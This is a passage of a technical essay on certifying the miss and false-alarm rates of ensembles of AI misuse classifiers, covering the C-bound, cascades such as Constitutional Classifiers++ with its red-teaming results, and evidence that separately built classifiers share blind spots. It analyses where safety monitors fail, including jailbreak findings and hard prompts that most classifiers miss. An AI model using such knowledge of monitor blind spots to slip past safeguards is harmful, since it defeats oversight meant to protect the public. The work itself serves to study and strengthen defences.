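The C-bound gives the highest limit on five of the seven tasks and the second-highest on the other two. It does poorly with weak voters such as decision stumps. For accurate classifiers like those in the worked example, the C-bound, tandem-loss, offset and partition certificates all lie between 3.0% and 5.6%. The binomial and disintegrated certificates are much lower because they use the vote's own errors.

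A low certificate does not make a vote useful, as the Adult data set shows. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The votes drawn by Bastian and colleagues' method had a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs. According to Masegosa and colleagues, the rarer label makes up 24.08% of this data set, so the votes were almost certainly giving everyone the same label. The tandem-loss method produced a much better vote, with a test error of 17.0%, but its certificate was 53.3%.

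### Choosing a certificate

For certifying the error rate of one particular vote, the C-bound is not the best choice in any of the following situations.

| Situation | Suitable certificate | What it certifies | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, any number of voters | Binomial limit | One fixed vote | The limit depends only on the vote's errors: 0.047% for one error in 10,000 |
| Fixed weights, scarce labels | Binomial limit | One fixed vote | 1,000 examples without an error give 0.30% |
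| Learned weights, few voters | Binomial limit with a union bound | Every candidate vote | Covering all 81 votes of five classifiers gives 0.098% |
| Learned weights, many voters, ample labels | Binomial limit on a part of the sample not used for learning | One fixed vote | One error in the remaining 5,000 examples gives 0.095% |
| Learned weights, many voters, too few labels to split | Disintegrated bound | One vote, drawn once | It uses the vote's own errors and the whole sample |
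| Voters trained on resamples of the only labelled data | Tandem-loss or factor-two bound | A fixed vote with any weighting | The examples omitted from each resample replace a separate test set |

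## What if misuse is rare and a miss costs more than a false alarm?

All the certificates so far limit the share of all exchanges that the vote gets wrong. When misuse is rare, this share depends almost entirely on benign exchanges. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is misuse and five voters never flag anything. Then R is 0.1% and d is 0, so the C-bound certifies a vote error of at most 0.4%. The limit is correct, since the true vote error is 0.1%, but the system catches no misuse.

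Counting the vote's own errors does not solve this problem. If the never-flagging system made ten errors on 10,000 exchanges, its binomial limit would be 0.17%. Useful classifiers look worse by the same measure. If each voter caught 90% of misuse and flagged 1% of benign exchanges, R would be 1.0%, ten times the never-flagging system's error rate of 0.1%.

A developer who trains or selects classifiers for low overall error can end up with a system like this. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A robot fails when the sum of two random numbers, each between −1 and 1, is at least 1, and the predictor is given only one of the numbers. Failures happen 12.5% of the time, but failure is never more likely than success, whatever number the predictor is given. The predictor with the fewest errors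 therefore never predicts a failure, even with unlimited training data.

### One certificate for each kind of error

Because the C-bound holds for any distribution of examples, a developer can apply it separately to misuse and benign exchanges. For misuse, R is the voters' average miss rate, d is how often they disagree, and the bound limits the vote's miss rate. For benign exchanges, the same formula limits the vote's false-alarm rate.

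This shows the problem with the voters that never flag anything. Their R on misuse is 100%, and the C-bound applies only when R is below one half, so it gives no limit on their miss rate.

Suppose a more useful system has five equally weighted voters that each miss 10% of misuse and flag 1% of benign exchanges, with independent errors within each class. The C-bound is then 10.1% for the ensemble's miss rate and 0.82% for its false-alarm rate, while the true rates are 0.86% and 0.001%. To certify both limits jointly at 95% confidence, the developer can compute each at 97.5%.

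When misuse is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one exchange in 1,000 is misuse, a rate of 0.82% would produce about eight false alarms for every case of misuse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be true. With attacks at 2%, 11.7% of alerts were true when all the benign runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were true when they were all hard cases. The false-alarm certificate therefore needs benign examples in the same mix that real users send.

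Farid and colleagues certify a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, with weights that reflect how much each kind of error matters. A developer who has a separate limit on each rate can compute a weighted sum of those limits afterwards, and can change the weights without a new test.

A developer could also certify a narrower class of misuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A jailbreak gets a model to answer despite its safeguards. The figure applies only to exchanges that use this technique and does not bound the miss rate for other misuse.

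### The price in labelled misuse

The precision of the miss-rate certificate depends on the number of labelled misuse examples, not the number of benign ones. If one exchange in 1,000 is misuse, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges contains only about ten misuse examples.

The next table gives 95% limits on the vote's miss rate for the five voters that each miss 10% of misuse. It assumes that the observed R and d equal their true values and that the vote misses the expected number of cases, rounded to a whole number.

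| Labelled misuse | Random exchanges to label | Cases missed | Binomial limit | PAC-Bound 0 | PAC-Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 4.7% | 46% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 9 | 1.6% | 28% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 86 | 1.0% | 22% | 14% |

The binomial limit is again far lower than the others, but it still requires many cases of misuse. Even if the vote misses none of them, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 cases, as *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) calculates, and a 1% limit takes 299. If one exchange in 1,000 is misuse, finding that many cases means labelling about 59,000 or 299,000 random exchanges.

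PAC-Bayes bounds for separate classes have the same constraint. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, bound all the rates at which a randomly drawn voter confuses one label with another. Their allowance for sampling error depends on the size of the smallest class. With three labels, 1,000 examples of the rarest label and voter weights unchanged from the prior, that allowance is 0.46, which is too large to be useful here. Farid and colleagues had an easier problem because about a quarter of the flights in their standard drone test ended in a collision, so 10,000 simulated environments contained some 2,500 failures.

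Developers can find misuse faster by labelling suspicious exchanges more often than others, but they then have to weight each example to correct for this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) measures the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose a developer finds 90 cases among suspicious exchanges, each with weight 1, and ten among the rest, each with weight 100. These 100 cases give only about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones. If the developer labelled only exchanges that some voter had flagged, the sample would contain no misuse that every voter misses, and the estimated miss rate would be too low.

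Labelling errors also matter more when misuse is rare. If one exchange in 1,000 is misuse, and a labeller correctly marks all misuse but also marks one benign exchange in 1,000 as misuse, about half of the labelled "misuse" is benign. A vote that correctly passed those benign exchanges would appear to miss about half of all misuse.

The developer can no longer use unlabelled traffic to estimate the disagreement for the miss-rate certificate, which must be measured on misuse alone. Masegosa and colleagues could use unlabelled data because their bound concerns the error on all examples. Disagreement on misuse can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If one example in 1,000 is misuse, that whole range changes the overall disagreement by only 0.05 percentage points, from 1.58% to 1.63% for the five voters above. Unlabelled traffic is still useful for the false-alarm certificate, because almost all of it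 is benign.

### Rules other than a majority

If a miss costs much more than a false alarm, a developer may want to block an exchange even when most voters consider it benign. The C-bound extends easily to such rules. As before, let W be the total weight of the voters that are wrong on an example. On misuse, these are the voters that pass it, and on benign exchanges, the voters that flag it. Let c be the cut-off, the smallest value of W at which the system makes an error. If the mean of W is below c, Cantelli's inequality gives

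error rate ≤ Var(W) / (Var(W) + (c − mean of W)²).

W has mean R and variance e − R², both measured on the class in question. Setting c to one half gives the C-bound. *On Generalizing the C-Bound to the Multiclass and Multi-label Settings* (Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues, 2015) proves an equivalent result by comparing the weight on the correct label with an adjustable threshold. The offset formula of Wu and colleagues adapts in the same way, with c in place of one half.

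Suppose that three equally weighted voters each miss 10% of misuse and flag 1% of benign exchanges, with independent errors within each class. If the system blocks whenever any voter flags, it misses misuse only when all three voters miss it, so c is 1 for the miss rate. One wrong flag causes a false alarm, so c is one third for the false-alarm rate. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones. Each limit in the table is the smaller of the Cantelli limit and the Markov limit, which is R/c.

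| Block if | True miss rate | Limit | True false-alarm rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any voter flags | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.97% | 3.0% |
| at least two flag | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.03% | 0.76% |
| all three flag | 27.1% | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.34% |

In a million exchanges with 1,000 cases of misuse, the any-flag rule misses one case and raises about 29,700 false alarms. The majority rule misses 28 cases and raises about 300 false alarms. The any-flag rule raises about 1,100 more false alarms for each additional case it catches, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. The limits alone give a break-even ratio of about 450, so a developer who relied on them would choose the any-flag rule too readily.

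An advantage of the any-flag rule for certification is that its limit on the miss rate never exceeds the voters' average miss rate, because the variance of W cannot exceed R(1 − R). In this example, three copies of one classifier get a limit of 10% under the any-flag rule, while the C-bound for their majority vote would be 36%. With an error correlation of 0.4 on misuse, the any-flag limit would be about 6%. On benign exchanges, measuring disagreement does not improve on the 3.0% limit given by adding the three false-alarm rates.

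Choosing a different cut-off can also improve the certificate for an ordinary majority. For three equally weighted voters, using a cut-off of two thirds instead of one half lowers the limit on the miss rate from 15.8% to 8.5%. For the earlier five voters with a 2% error rate, a cut-off of three fifths lowers the limit from 1.7% to 1.2%.

### Why two voters cannot form a useful majority

Two equally weighted voters either agree or tie. If the system blocks on a tie, a flag from either voter is enough to block, which is the any-flag rule. If it passes on a tie, it blocks only when both voters flag. With unequal weights, the heavier voter always decides.

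The C-bound cannot help either. For two equally weighted voters, R is the probability that both are wrong plus half the probability that exactly one is. The disagreement d equals the second term, because two random draws pick the same voter half the time. R is therefore at least d, so the C-bound is never below the factor-two bound.

Combining two classifiers can still help if they output scores instead of labels, because a high-confidence score from one can then outweigh a low-confidence score from the other.

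### How Constitutional Classifiers++ combines two scores

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a documented example of such a combination. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

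Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned it in three steps:

- They replaced the prompt classifier and the response classifier with one *exchange classifier*, which judges the response together with the prompt. This improved robustness but cost 50% more.
- They added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the more accurate one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement, a *cascade*, to Viola and Jones's work on detecting objects in images in 2001.
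- They replaced the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model produces these numbers anyway while it writes a response, so the probe costs almost nothing.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The scores are logits, which are positive when the estimated probability of harm is above 50%. If the probe gave −1 and the classifier +3, the final score would be +0.8, which is positive like the classifier's score even though the classifier has the smaller weight.

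The researchers compared pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards (*red-teamers*). They set each system's threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of the chats in a public collection. The probe paired with the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks. Pairing the Haiku classifier with a smaller language model took more compute and let through more. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also had a lower rank correlation than those of the two language models, which fits the idea that pairing a probe with a language model gives less similar errors than pairing two language models.

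This is fairly good evidence for mixing types of classifier, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which makes the results somewhat too favourable, although equal weights did almost as well for the winning pair. Also, a certificate depends on how often two classifiers miss the same attack, and a rank correlation between their scores does not determine that.

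The next table compares the four systems. A *high-risk vulnerability* is a strategy that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative cost | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
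| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a strategy that drew answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But if the final system and the previous generation were equally vulnerable per attempt, and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. In the same comparison with the cascade without a probe, such a result would occur about half of the time.

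The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues define the rate as the share of all queries refused, whereas Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. If misuse is rare, both definitions give nearly the same upper limit on false alarms. False alarms cannot outnumber refusals, so the false-alarm rate that month was at most about 0.05%. A developer can calculate this limit without labelling anything. The refusal rate is no evidence about misses, since a system that never flags anything has a refusal rate of zero.

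### Which parts a C-bound could cover

The formula in R and d does not suit this system. If the probe and the classifier each voted "misuse" or "benign" with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the ensemble's decision would always match the probe's vote.

A more general version of the C-bound, which Laviolette and colleagues state for voters that output real numbers, could cover the combined score. Here M is the amount by which the final score exceeds the refusal threshold on a misuse exchange, and the miss rate of this stage is at most the variance of M divided by the mean of M². If M had a mean of 4, the limit would be 5.9% with a standard deviation of 1 and 20% with a standard deviation of 2. To certify such a limit from a sample, the developer would also have to cap the scores, because the usual PAC-Bayes inequalities require quantities with a known range.

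The cascade misses misuse if the probe fails to escalate it or if the final score is too low, so its miss rate is at most the sum of the two probabilities. The probability that the probe fails to escalate misuse needs a separate limit. A binomial limit is the natural choice because the C-bound relies on disagreement between classifiers, and the probe decides alone whether to escalate.

The certificate also has to treat a whole exchange as one example, because the system checks the response repeatedly as the model writes it, and these checks depend on one another. Farid and colleagues face the same problem with a robot's camera images. They count each complete run as a single example, which is right or wrong as a whole, so the images within a run need not be independent.

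A binomial limit on the complete system would avoid most of this work. It covers the probe, threshold, classifier and weights together, and requires only a count of the misuse exchanges that get through. Neither this limit nor the C-bound certificate applies to traffic that bypasses the classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap of this kind.

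The C-bound for majority votes would become relevant if a developer had at least three classifiers that classified every exchange. Anthropic has since added a possible source of another vote. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both fail to flag does not count as a miss. A probe and a self-assessment also rely on the same model's internal computations, so they may well fail on the same exchanges.

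## Does building classifiers separately make their errors independent?

No, classifiers built by teams that never communicate still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for almost everyone. Software engineers found the same problem in the 1980s when they studied *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system outputs the majority's answer.

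### Why separately built programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from a large population of programmers who could each write the program. The *difficulty* of an input, θ, is the share of this population whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random and work separately, both of their programs fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

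probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the programs failed independently, the rate at which they fail together would equal the squared mean. The variance cannot be negative, so separately built programs fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

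The same formula gives the joint error, e, of an ensemble. With n equally weighted voters, two random draws pick the same voter with probability 1/n, and that voter errs with probability r, the mean of θ. On average over the population, therefore,

e = r/n + (1 − 1/n)(r² + variance of θ).

The error correlation, φ, is the variance of θ divided by r(1 − r).

These are averages over all the teams that might have built the classifiers. A particular pair may overlap less, or not at all, so a developer has to measure the overlap in the actual ensemble.

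Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented populations, no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail, and the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. A vote of five programs fails about a hundred times less often than one program, but it would fail more than 100,000 times less often if the programs failed independently. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

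### How a few hard prompts limit a vote

Suppose that separately built classifiers each have a 1% chance of missing a prompt for 95% of misuse prompts, and a 60% chance for the remaining 5%, which might be requests in specialist jargon. Suppose also that the classifiers' misses are independent on any given prompt. Each classifier then misses 3.95% of prompts on average. Two classifiers both miss 1.81% of prompts, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent across all prompts, and the correlation between their errors, φ, is about 0.44.

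The next table shows the miss rate of an equally weighted vote. The factor-two bound is 7.9% in every row.

| Voters | True miss rate | Miss rate if errors were independent | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95% | 3.95% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.46% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.06% | 8.9% |
| 17 | 4.0% | below 0.000001% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 0 | 7.2% |

Three voters work best here. Adding more barely helps on the easy prompts, which the vote already gets right, and makes the vote worse on the hard ones, where most voters are wrong. With 17 or more voters, the vote misses more misuse than its average member does.

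Eckhardt and Lee had already derived the limit that *Odds Law* gives for large votes, which here is the 5% share of hard prompts. They also proved that if no input causes more than half of the population of programs to fail, a vote among any odd number of programs is, on average, at least as reliable as a single program.

The C-bound is above the true miss rate in every row, so correlation weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. The C-bound needs 13 voters to fall below the factor-two bound, and it can't fall below the average miss rate with any number of voters. The independence formula is wrong by a factor of seven with only three voters.

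### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

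Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

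Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some of the shared failures happened because programmers had the same misconception. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

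Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for one program and 0.004% for a vote among three, roughly an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs were too small, the testing too light and the student programmers' methods too casual. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

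Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than the critics' own programs, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults instead of testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. One of the critics was on the team for a NASA study of 20 programs that also rejected independence.

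The reply is convincing on the question of independence, but it does not establish how much failures overlap in other applications. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a majority of failing programs outvotes the correct ones only if the failing programs give similar wrong answers. This objection has less force for misuse classifiers than it had for software, because with only two labels, misuse and benign, classifiers that are wrong on the same input always give the same wrong answer.

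AI-written programs fail together too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code lists the number of inputs, out of a million, on which two or more programs failed:

| Language | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
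|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

Using agents from different vendors therefore did not make the failures independent. The observed counts are almost the same in all three languages, which may mean that the agents misunderstood the same parts of the specification.

Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Misuse classifiers have a milder version of this problem. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of misuse, and a test on 1,000 misuse examples finds none that both miss. We would expect this result if their errors were independent, but at 95% confidence the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That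 rate corresponds to a φ of 0.29, which is too high for any number of such classifiers to pass the average-voter threshold.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A or θ_B. For one program built by each method,

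probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

A mixed pair is also never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs. The square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative, so the mean of θ_A × θ_B is at most the average of the means of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair can, however, be worse than two programs built by the better method.

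In the earlier example, suppose a second method also produces classifiers with an average miss rate of 3.95%, but with its own set of hard prompts. The joint miss rate of a mixed pair depends on how far the two sets overlap:

| Overlap between the sets of hard prompts | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.81% |
| Half | 0.94% |
| None | 0.07% |

With no overlap, the joint miss rate is less than half of the 0.16% that independence would give. A developer should therefore look for methods that tend to miss different prompts. Two teams that work separately but use the same data and the same kind of model may build classifiers that tend to miss the same ones.

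### How strongly language models' errors overlap

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in language models that answer questions or judge other models' output. These models are not misuse classifiers, so the results indicate what to expect but cannot replace measuring the actual ensemble.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The first covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the second covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

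The researchers then used a regression to find out which pairs agreed most:

- Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on the smaller one.
- A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard, the only one with data on architecture.
- If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed 5 points more often on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 points more often on the smaller one.

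The effect of accuracy is a problem for developers, because choosing the best available models may also mean choosing models that make similar errors. But this measure cannot be converted into φ. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is always 100% when there are only two labels. A majority vote between two labels depends on how often the models are wrong on the same item.

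Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ directly. Nine language models from seven families made judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three data sets and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct.

| Data set | Number of labels | φ | Effective number of voters | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
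|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 3 | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2 | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Going from five judges to nine raised the effective number of voters only from 1.96 to 2.18.

Kohli also checked whether the judges failed together on the items that divided the human annotators. The level of human disagreement on the MNLI items, grouped into three levels, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy that independence would predict. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's model, which defines difficulty relative to the population that supplies the voters. Inputs that are easy for people can be hard for most language models, so a developer cannot rely on human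 intuition to find them.

If misuse classifiers with a 2% error rate had a φ of 0.39, seven of them would bring the C-bound below the factor-two bound, but no number of classifiers would bring it below 2%. Misuse classifiers may not have a similar φ, because Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the MNLI items, and the sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagree.

Weak members can also make a vote less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The researchers attribute this to correlated errors, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

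Correlation is only part of the explanation, because each model had one vote even though their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The vote was about ten points more accurate than the average model. But 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have reached about 98% by voting, so correlation removed most of the possible gain.

The models also answered more like others of similar ability than like others from the same vendor. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Buying classifiers from different companies may therefore add less diversity than it seems to.

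### Lower correlation can leave the joint error almost unchanged

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a task closer to misuse detection. Fifteen open-weight models from five families judged whether claims were true or false. The researchers measured how often two models both accept a false claim, which corresponds to two classifiers both missing the same misuse. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation φ,

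joint error = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is the joint error of two different voters. A developer can reduce it by making the classifiers more accurate or by making their errors less correlated. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of misuse and φ is 0.36, so 4.2% of misuse gets past both. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, and so does lowering both miss rates to 8% with φ unchanged.

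The results fit this arithmetic. With one type of linear probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while the joint error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which pair was chosen mattered far more than whether its members came from different families.

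Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", of which exactly one was true. Two models that each accept both claims must share an error. The method is hard to apply to misuse detection, because a misuse prompt has no natural opposite that must be benign.

### Mixed ensembles of safety classifiers

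There is less evidence on safety classifiers themselves. Young tested ten guard models, and on 20.1% of the prompts at least seven of them were wrong. If ten independent models were each wrong half of the time, seven or more would be wrong on only 17% of prompts. The errors of Young's models must therefore have been positively correlated unless their average error rate was above 50%.

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three different models with a committee of three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed committees were all 20 possible combinations of three from six small language models that differed in design and training. The three copies could differ only through random variation in their outputs. Each committee judged five models' responses to 5,000 prompts, and a much larger language model supplied the reference labels.

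The figures for the mixed committees are medians over the 20 combinations.

| Model whose responses were judged | Miss rate, mixed | Miss rate, copies | False-alarm rate, mixed | False-alarm rate, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 56.4% | 50.4% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 78.4% | 69.4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 62.1% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
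| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8% | 63.4% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the GLM rows, where mixing reduced false alarms and raised the share of flags that were correct. But in all five rows the typical mixed committee did better on one kind of error and worse on the other. Changing the threshold can have the same effect, so these figures are only weak evidence that diversity itself helped. The miss rates are also too high for a useful certificate.

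A more encouraging result comes from Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*. They combined three small neural networks that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The networks had deliberately different training:

- One rarely raised false alarms.
- One learned from equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, which made it more sensitive to jailbreaks.
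- One learned to distinguish 15 classes, most of them types of attack, and contributed its estimate that the prompt was not benign.

The system averages their scores. On 200 prompts held out from development, it reached an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.650 for the first network alone. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The gain is substantial, but the test was small, and at the threshold with the best F1 score the system flagged 53% of benign prompts.

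Adding a voter that differs from the others does not always improve the ensemble. An earlier version had a false-alarm rate of 33% on a 50-prompt test because the sensitive network made it flag too many prompts. The final version reduced this rate to 10%.

### Which differences seem to help

None of these studies isolates the effect of any one kind of difference between misuse classifiers on how often they err together. Combined with Littlewood and Miller's model, however, the studies suggest which kinds of difference a developer might explore.

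**Training data.** *GuardNet* is the best example of a gain from training classifiers differently. Changing only the random starting point is probably not enough, since Theisen and colleagues found that voting helped little across 25 separately pre-trained copies of BERT. Training on data that covers a known blind spot is more promising. For instance, a classifier trained on financial misuse may correctly label prompts that general-purpose classifiers often misclassify.

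**Base model.** Jiao and colleagues gained more from combining detectors built on different model families than from combining detectors built on the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture share more mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of using a different base model may be small, and that it can disappear if that model is also less accurate.

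A classifier that sees the response can catch misuse that looks harmless in the prompt, so it should tend to make errors on different exchanges from a classifier that sees only the prompt. But one classifier that sees the whole exchange may work better than a combination of two that each see part of it, as Anthropic found with its exchange classifier.

**Internal and external signals.** Pairing a probe with a language-model classifier worked well in Constitutional Classifiers++, but this does not mean that probes fail independently of one another. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced text answers with probes for both models in a pair, the joint error fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.28 instead of 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues did not test a probe paired with a text classifier, so their result does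 not contradict the one in Constitutional Classifiers++.

### Why a correlation measured elsewhere does not transfer

Error correlation depends on the traffic as well as on the classifiers. In the earlier example, the classifiers miss easy prompts 1% of the time and hard prompts 60% of the time. If only the share of hard prompts changes, φ changes too:

| Share of hard prompts | Average miss rate | φ |
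|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.22 |
| 5% | 3.95% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 12.8% | 0.50 |

A developer should therefore not calculate a certificate using φ from a published benchmark. The C-bound does not need φ, because the measured disagreement already reflects it. In the ensemble with unlimited voters, for instance, disagreement on misuse is 4.3%, compared with 7.6% for independent voters with the same miss rate. The lower disagreement raises the C-bound from zero to 7.2%.

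## What if the classifiers and the test share data or labels?

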